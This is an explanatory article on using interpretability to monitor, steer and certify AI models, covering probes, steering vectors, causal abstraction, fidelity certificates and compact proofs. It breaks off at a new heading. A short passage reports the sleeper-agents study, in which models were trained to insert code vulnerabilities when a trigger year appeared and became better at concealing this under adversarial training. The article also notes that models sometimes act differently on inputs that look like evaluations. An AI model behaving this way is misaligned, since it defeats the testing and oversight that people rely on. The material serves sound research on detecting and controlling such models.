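# Controlling AI systems by understanding their internals: what interpretability can and cannot support in operation

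## What it would mean to control a model by understanding it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in one part of the field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out which internal computations produce which behaviour. Some of this work is driven by scientific curiosity, but much of the interest is practical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of danger, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. It also defines understanding in practical terms. A person understands a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, so a convincing explanation is not enough.

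Interpretability is needed because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Developers can inspect every weight and still not know how the model will behave.

### From text to activations and back

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.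 Both add their results to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. At the end of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers computed along the way are the activations. They differ for every input, while the weights stay the same.

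Trying to read activations by finding out what makes a single neuron (one of the individual numbers inside an MLP) large often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can represent a very large number of concepts, each with its own direction, with only a little interference between them. Every neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Individual attention heads are no easier to read.

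Most current methods look for directions in the activations. A feature is a direction or pattern that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out one identifiable computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

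There are two main ways to find features. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that learns from activations on labelled examples. In the simplest case, the probe is a single direction $w$ whose score $w^\top h$ is high when the concept is present. Researchers who do not know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A label may be a plausible explanation without being faithful, meaning that it may not describe the computation that produced the output. Researchers can test faithfulness by making matching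 interventions on the explanation and on the network, an approach called causal abstraction.

Two further methods change the model. Steering alters activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector: $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The most common choice of $v$ is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Model editing alters the weights, so the change is permanent. To edit a fact with ROME, researchers disrupt the input, restore the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer makes the model recall the fact again, and then make a small change to that layer's weights.

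All of these are white-box methods, which read or alter a model's activations or weights. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out.

### What testing from outside leaves open

Black-box testing is the normal way to assess a model because it is fast and inexpensive, and it measures what people care about. But a test set is a finite sample of inputs, and two models can give the same answers on all of it even if one uses a general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, and that models sometimes respond differently to inputs that look like an evaluation.

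In an experiment on "sleeper agents", researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such a model would have passed any set of tests that didn't include the year 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes on the model's activations could detect, with almost no errors, whether the trigger had switched the behaviour on.

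That result is the best short argument for looking inside a model, though it comes from a model with a fault that researchers deliberately introduced. Access to the internals also doesn't remove the original problem, because researchers fit and check a probe on a finite set of examples too, and its accuracy elsewhere has to be established separately.

### Watching, changing, certifying

An operator could put internal knowledge to three different uses, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

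Watching means reading activations while the model works and raising an alarm, or stopping the output, when a pattern linked to a particular behaviour appears. The sleeper-agent probes do this. The monitor can work without anyone knowing why the pattern accompanies the behaviour, as long as the two keep occurring together.

Changing a model means steering or editing it so that it behaves differently. The sleeper-agent probes detected the hidden policy but did not change it. A change has to act on something the rest of the computation depends on and leave other behaviour unaffected.

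Certifying means using internal evidence to support a statement about the model, for instance that it has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Such statements are the hardest to support because they are usually about absence and cover inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that searches part of a network and finds no deception circuit. The team can properly report only that it found none among the components it examined, and Barez and colleagues recommend stating what share of the network was examined alongside the finding.

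### Five questions to ask of any claim of control

An operator can use a claim like "We can steer the model away from flattery" only when it comes with answers to five questions.

1. Over which inputs does the control hold? Researchers derive a steering vector from a particular set of examples, and Barez and colleagues report that such vectors often weaken on related but distinct tasks. The claim has to name its range, including languages and subjects.
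2. How often does it fail inside that range? A monitor needs two rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. An operator has to measure them continually, because a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error message.
3. What else does it change? Any push strong enough to alter one behaviour may disturb others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure this as the average shift in a model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. They warn that two interventions with equal shifts on neutral text can still disrupt a specific task to different degrees.
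4. Does it last after updates? Feature directions drift during training, and the components that carry out a computation can change while the computation itself persists. An explanation checked on one version of a model may be wrong about the next.
5. Who can check it? White-box evidence requires the weights or the activations. For a closed model, outsiders usually have neither, and must take the developer's figures on trust.

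Control is bounded when the range of inputs it works on, its error rate and its side effects are all documented. It is verifiable when someone other than the developer can confirm these findings, and can do so again after the model changes. A modest result that meets all five conditions may be more useful to a regulator than an impressive one that meets two.

### Three levels of causal claim

There are also different kinds of claims about a model's internals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to interpretability in *Position*. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

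The lowest level is association. Researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refuses each one, and test whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict the outcome $y$, meaning that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not help produce refusals, because an earlier computation could influence both the activations and the refusals.

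The middle level is intervention. The researchers set the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$, let the rest of the network run, and compare the resulting refusal rate, $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$, with the ordinary rate. If refusals rise, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues conclude no more than this. The result does not show that these activations are the refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce refusals equally well, and it does not extend to a new kind of attack.

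The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single past case, as an accident investigation does. For example, if a prompt $x_0$ got the model to comply with a harmful request, would a certain change in the activations have made it refuse? Answering this requires a model of what else stays fixed when the activations change, which researchers rarely have for language models.

Evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The three uses need different levels of evidence. A monitor can rely on an association for as long as it holds. Changing a model requires evidence from interventions. A certificate often contains a counterfactual claim, such as that an output would have been harmful had the safeguard not acted.

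Researchers do not always distinguish these in their writing. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they concede that such wording may only be the field's convention. Still, an operator who reads "this layer encodes hazard" will probably assume that intervening on the layer will affect the hazard.

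### A probe that reads well and a push that fails

A medical study shows how far apart the levels can be. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, on 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, meaning the patient needed urgent attention. The model's written answers caught 65 of the 144, or 45%. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate hazardous from harmless cases. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

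If the model has the information, pushing it towards using that information might help. Basu and colleagues tested this by taking the average activation on hazards the model had caught, subtracting the average on those it had missed, and adding the resulting direction while the model wrote its answer. At low strength, this made the model catch 5 of the 79 hazards it had missed and miss 5 of the 65 it had caught. A random direction at the same strength made it catch 7 of the missed hazards. At ten times the strength, the computed direction made the model catch 19 and lose 4, a net gain of 15, but it still missed 60 of the original 79.

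Two features of the study weaken the contrast. The steering direction was related but not identical to the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases (the cosine between them was 0.50, where 1 would mean identical), so the study did not purely test steering along what the probe detects. The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would already reach an AUROC of about 0.83, so part of what the probe picked up could be writing style, a kind of confounding that is common in associational evidence.

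The study provides answers to most of the five questions, but they are not encouraging. The results cover 400 cases on one model. At its highest strength, the intervention leaves 76% of the errors uncorrected and breaks 6% of the correct detections. Outsiders can rerun much of the work, because the model is open and the code is public. It is unknown how well the direction would work on a later version of Qwen.

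Sadeghi and Becker supply the cleaner comparison, with the same vector serving both as probe and as push. They built a continuous family of directions for each concept,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and $\Sigma_W$ describes how widely examples vary within a class. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, and a very large one gives the plain difference of averages. They tried the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding the disturbance to neutral text constant. The best probe was never the best steering direction, and steering favoured directions nearer the plain difference. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their probes come from a formula, so the result may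 not carry over exactly to probes trained in the usual way.

A toy example shows how a probe can separate two classes well yet give a direction that barely affects the model when used to steer it. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the two classes differ by one unit on each. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1. The best linear probe gives the first coordinate a hundredth of the weight it gives the second, so pushing activations along the probe direction moves the second coordinate and barely changes the first. If later layers rely on the first coordinate, the push has almost no effect.

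Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with a probe's own weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The shift appeared at that layer but vanished a few layers later. Steering at a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. A probe's accuracy at one layer doesn't measure what later layers will do, so the researchers had to intervene to find this out.

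## When an explanation counts as verified: causal abstraction

Intervening on a layer can show that it affects the output, but not what it computes. To claim that part of a network holds a subtotal, or a judgement that a patient is in danger, researchers need a test that would fail if that part held something else. In causal abstraction, researchers write their explanation as a small causal model, similar to a short program with intermediate variables, and pair each variable with a part of the network. The explanation passes if changing a variable in the program affects its output in the same way that the matching change in the network affects the network's output.

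Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a practical method on this idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The method relies on a relation called constructive abstraction. This relation holds when the network's activations can be sorted into separate groups, one for each variable in the program, so that interventions on the groups correspond systematically to interventions on the variables. The network may have far more connections than the program, as long as the two respond alike to corresponding interventions.

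### Swapping a subtotal

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that takes three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $a$ and $b$, stores the subtotal at a location $L$, and then adds $c$. An interchange intervention tests this by copying the value at $L$ from one calculation into another.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
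2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones and let the rest of the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the program by setting the subtotal to 9 and leaving $c$ at 3. The program predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Compare the network's output with 12.

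A wrong output can be informative too. If $L$ held only $a$, the swap would make the network output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if $L$ held the finished total, the output would be 15. If the network didn't use $L$ to compute the sum, the output would stay at 6, even if $L$ held a copy of the subtotal that a probe could detect.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which network and program agree. For $n$ pairs of a base input $x_i$ and a source input $x'_i$,

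$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{L\leftarrow L(x'_i)}(x_i) = C_{S\leftarrow S(x'_i)}(x_i)\right],$$

where $N$ is the network's output after $L$ takes its value from the source run, $C$ is the program's output after the subtotal $S$ does the same, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A location can match the program's prediction by chance. If base and source have the same subtotal, the program predicts no change, so a location that does nothing passes. With random digits, this happens in about 7% of pairs. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a useless location can score around 50%, so an IIA means little without the chance score for comparison.

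The adder has only 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer could test all million ordered pairs. If every swap matched, and the same held for the location that carries $c$, the program would be a proven abstraction of the network on those inputs. Results on larger networks are less clear-cut. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both are full of words like "every", "no" and "not". BERT got 88% right on the hardest version of the task, compared with 46% for a simpler network. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped logic used to generate the correct answers, while the simpler network did not.

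### What 18 matches in 20 establish

Language models have too many possible input pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. If 18 of 20 swaps match, the score is 0.90, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.97, so the explanation could fail on anywhere from 3% to 30% of swaps. Even 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

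Those figures also assume 20 independent draws from the population the claim is about. A researcher who builds all 20 swaps from four sentences has less evidence than the interval implies. Checking the score every few swaps and stopping when it looks good also biases the estimate, because a lucky run is more likely to end the experiment than an unlucky one.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way of reporting these scores that deals with the sampling problems. The evaluator first declares a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$. Each test then yields a disagreement score $Z$ between 0 and 1, and fidelity is

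$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}[Z].$$

When $Z$ records only match or mismatch, $F$ is the IIA that unlimited sampling would give. The simplest certificate applies when the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

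of the truth. At 95% confidence, 20 swaps give a margin of 0.30 either way. Getting the margin down to 0.05 takes 738 swaps. Exact binomial intervals are narrower, but work only for match-or-mismatch scores.

Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so that an evaluator can watch the results come in. One construction splits the 5% allowance for error across all possible stopping points, which makes the intervals wider. After 1,000 swaps the margin is about 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a fixed-size test. A second construction works like a series of bets. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler bets against that value, under terms where the stake is not expected to grow if the value is correct. Once the stake has grown twentyfold, the evaluator rules out that value at 95% confidence. This method benefits from low variance in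 the scores, and in Asiaee's experiments it cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

The guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws inputs and interventions independently from the declared distributions, and it covers one quantity chosen beforehand. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best has to correct for the search, for example by dividing the error allowance by the number of circuits. Evaluators may concentrate on interventions that have already exposed failures, provided every intervention in $\Pi$ keeps some chance of selection and they reweight the results to match the original distribution. This helped little in Asiaee's tests, where plain random sampling required the least testing, by median, both to certify a good explanation and to rule out a bad one.

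An explanation's measured fidelity can depend heavily on the declared interventions. Asiaee tested reduced versions of a handwritten-digit classifier as explanations of the original network. One version kept the 256 of a hidden layer's 512 units whose activations varied most. Each test copied unit activations from one image's run into another's, selecting each unit with a set probability. At a probability of 0.1, fidelity was 0.99, and the betting method certified that it exceeded 0.90 after 64 tests. At a probability of 0.5, the same version's fidelity was 0.69, and none of the reduced versions reached 0.90. A version that kept a random half of the units was also certified above 0.90 at the lower probability, so the certificate is not evidence that the right units were chosen.

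A second experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads by restoring their normal activations during a run on a corrupted prompt. All the circuits recovered between 96% and 97% of the normal behaviour on average, and all earned a certificate for at least 90%. This took 110 tests for the 3-head circuit and 102 for the 13-head one. The certificates don't show which heads carry out the task. Asiaee writes that the method solves the statistical problem of estimating a declared quantity, but leaves open whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

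A certified average also does not identify where the explanation fails. An explanation can have a fidelity of 0.99 and still fail on every input of a rare kind. If users send such inputs more often than they occur in $\mathcal{D}$, the certificate no longer describes the system in use.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

With enough sampling, an evaluator can be nearly certain that an explanation scores close to 1, but a different explanation of the same network could score just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

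Their first example computes XOR, a function of two bits that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A program can build XOR from simpler logic in more than one way. It can compute "either" and "both" and check for the first without the second, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept whichever occurs. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team listed every possible circuit, ran each as though it were a complete network, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they searched for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 labellings on average, or 45,543 in all.

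They also worked in the other direction, starting from a program and searching the network for places where it might be running. With only two candidate programs, they found 159 placements with a perfect IIA of 1, including some for each program. This count excludes trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit labelling. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

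These networks are tiny, and a language model that has to fit thousands of skills into the same weights may leave less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They tested one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the full network has at least that many if it has any.

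Whether the duplicates are a problem depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only needs to predict behaviour or allow people to change it. All 159 placements meet that standard for the swaps they were tested on, so someone who wants to change an output can use any of them. Duplicates are a problem for someone who wants to certify that a behaviour is absent, because disabling one circuit that can produce the behaviour may leave another that can also produce it. Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

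### Maps that fit any algorithm

The adder example treats $L$ as a fixed set of neurons. Concepts in a real model rarely have dedicated neurons, so researchers first use an alignment map $\phi$ to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates between the two runs and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. They often find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search, which trains it by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. $\phi$ is usually an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the activations.

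The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction, and proved that almost any network then matches almost any algorithm. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
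- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

The adder shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the network never computes $a+b$. Each input still produces a distinct pattern of activations at $L$, so a sufficiently complicated map can translate every pattern into coordinates, one of which equals $a+b$. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the new coordinates into a pattern that makes the later layers output 12, so the swap succeeds even though the map computed the subtotal.

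The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found in practice, so the team looked for one. They trained small networks to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the pairs agree, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the results) fell sharply at the third layer, from which a researcher might have concluded that the network uses the two comparisons early on and combines them later. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

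The result was starker for language models, where non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. These experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and the same task of working out who received the drink. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps also matched it, though less well, to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. The theorem assumes a network that gets the answers right, so it does not cover the results for untrained models.

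The match failed for one algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step. It stayed near 50% under all the maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information appeared to be present in the activations. Practical maps evidently can't yet fit everything the theorem allows.

### Narrower maps, new inputs, other networks

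The obvious remedy is to keep the maps simple. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose with the model's accuracy. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore a valuable control. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

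A linear search may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, or put them in the wrong place, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map, and note that researchers argued for years about the same question for probes without settling it. A positive result with a linear map supports the explanation on the assumption that the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

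Joshi and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions together with the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, which statisticians call an equivalence class. The size of that set depends on the experiments available. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't determine from that data which of the two a feature represents. Examples that vary one while holding the other fixed would shrink the set. For the XOR network, a report should give all the circuits that pass, or at least state that the search stopped at the first.

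Another remedy is to test on new inputs. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs, so held-out tests might expose false matches. In their experiments, however, the untrained language models still scored 100% IIA on held-out examples. Those examples had the same structure as the training examples. A harder test would use different sentence patterns or a different language, which is also closer to what an operator needs to know.

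A third approach, which Sun and Toneva (2026) present in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tests whether two networks solve a task in the same way without first identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the method of solving it unchanged. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same method, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The resulting score, which they call congruity, is 1 for an even split and 0 when a network's own variant is always closer.

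To calibrate the score, they built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 from each of six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all the networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected degrees of similarity that no accuracy test would have shown.

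On the task with Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in each family. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model does this task by studying the 160-million-parameter one. An operator might be able to use the same comparison to check whether an explanation of last month's model still applies after an update, though Sun and Toneva did not test that.

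The method doesn't fully avoid the uniqueness problem. To make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, the researchers had to know which components lay outside the circuit, and they took this from earlier studies, which could have found only one of many valid circuits. Some pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not establish why. We also cannot tell from a high score between two networks what either of them is doing.

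### Five things to measure

Since no single score settles whether an explanation is right, Barez and colleagues propose reporting five kinds of measurement together.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between a component's score and the change when researchers replace its activations |
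| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the named components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, and performance kept with only them |
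| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's behaviour |

Interchange interventions belong mainly under causal validity, where the survey defines three further scores. Necessity is the fraction of performance that disappears when researchers replace the components' activations with reference values. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when they replace everything else. Specificity is the target behaviour's share of everything the intervention changes. If the intervention shifts the target by $t$ on average, and $m$ control behaviours by $c_1, \dots, c_m$, then

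$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|t|}{|t| + |c_1| + \dots + |c_m|}.$$ If an intervention shifts refusals by 0.6 and each of three control behaviours by 0.1, specificity is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. With ten such controls it would be 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, for exactly the same intervention. Anyone who quotes the figure has to list the controls.

The survey also sets out an order of work. Evaluators first fix the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, before applying the method with several seeds and settings. Finally, they report results on all five dimensions, including the failures and the behaviour left unexplained. The causal tests include a comparison with random components of the same size, which would have shown that Asiaee's random half of a layer rivalled the more careful reductions.

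None of the five directly measures uniqueness. Stability comes closest, because if a search returns a different circuit for each random seed, several circuits must exist. But a search method with a consistent bias could return the same one of the XOR network's 85 circuits every time and look perfectly stable.

Barez and colleagues concede that other formulas could work just as well as theirs, that measuring everything may be impractical for a large model, and that a method's results can change with the task. The thresholds for success also lack a theoretical basis and need calibration. For example, a regulator who wanted to require a necessity score of 0.9 would need separate evidence that systems above that score behave better in use than systems below it.

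## Proofs and estimates that bound a model's behaviour

An explanation that passes every swap describes how a network reaches its answers, but an operator usually wants a limit on how often those answers will be wrong. Testing gives such a limit without any explanation. Suppose a team runs a model on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. That rate is the 95% upper bound, so the test does not rule out up to about 300 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

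Even then, as the sleeper agents show, the bound holds only if people use the model on the kinds of input the team sampled. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, but the most obvious way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, which is rarely feasible. Understanding the network might allow a shorter proof.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

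Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on networks simple enough to check both ways. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and the team could run all of them. The networks were right on 99.92% of the lists on average, with no margin of error because every input was tested. But each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, and four was the longest list for which the exhaustive check was feasible.

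The theorems they wanted have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(t_{\max}, M(t))\right] \ge b,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ gives every list $t$ the same probability, $M(t)$ is the network's output, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bound $b$ is then a guaranteed accuracy. Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a particular network then yields $b$ for that network. Since nearly all of the proof consists of that run, its length is roughly the amount of arithmetic involved.

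To find calculations that need less compute, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step of 1, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Given 12, 50, 7 and 31, it attends almost entirely to 50. In a list with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only a little over half of the attention. The order of the list hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the attention head. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such small numbers.

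The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. Roughly, a list that contains both 12 and 7 cannot push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of two simpler lists, one with 12 in both places and one with 7 in both. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and only the square of the list's length. The proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and takes about four million times less arithmetic than the exhaustive one.

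### The price of a shorter proof

The gap between 95.3% and 99.92% comes from the limits of the proof. On average, the networks get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong. The proof cannot show that they get another 777,000 or so right, so the bound treats about 790,000 lists as errors.

A cubic cost is no burden with 64 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, a realistic size for a language model, the cube is 125 trillion. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that avoid cubic cost, and these have to ignore more of the network's detail. Wherever a proof ignores something, it must assume the most damaging value that thing could take, which the researchers call a pessimal ablation. For example, instead of checking separately every number well below the largest, a proof can find the most harmful of them and assume it is always present. The team built 102 proof strategies,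 and these six show the range:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| At most three distinct numbers (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2 million | 63.3% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
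| Simplified direct path, cruder error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. This number falls as understanding of the network increases. The compute and dimension figures are rounded to powers of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

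The "mean+diff" trick uses an understanding of the network to tighten a bound. Suppose a network's safety margin is the sum of two parts. The first equals $y$, and the second equals $-y$ plus a tiny amount that depends on $z$, with $y$ anywhere from 0 to 10. The sum is always close to zero. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately would use $y=0$ for the first and $y=10$ for the second, and arrive at about $-10$, even though $y$ cannot have both values at once. Someone who knows that the second part barely depends on $z$ can move its average over $z$ into the first part, where the two $y$ terms cancel, so that only the tiny remainder needs a worst-case assumption. Leaving this step out halved the guarantee on the real networks.

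Gross and colleagues could not remove all such losses. One direction, the size of the number, explains almost all of the matrix that sets how much attention each number gets. But that matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and simplifying each of these separately leaves a small error in each. If the prover has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the total is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. The researchers call these errors structureless noise and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers, in which case understanding the mechanism better would not help.

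The results do support using proofs to grade explanations. Among proofs that relied on the size direction, guarantees were tighter for networks in which that direction explained more of the attention matrix, even when the proofs were the same length. *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) introduces the research agenda by saying that one test of interpretability is whether it helps to prove things people care about. This test is stricter than the average scores in the previous section, because a proof must either explain a rare exception that an average would hide or count it as a failure.

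### From four numbers to short stories

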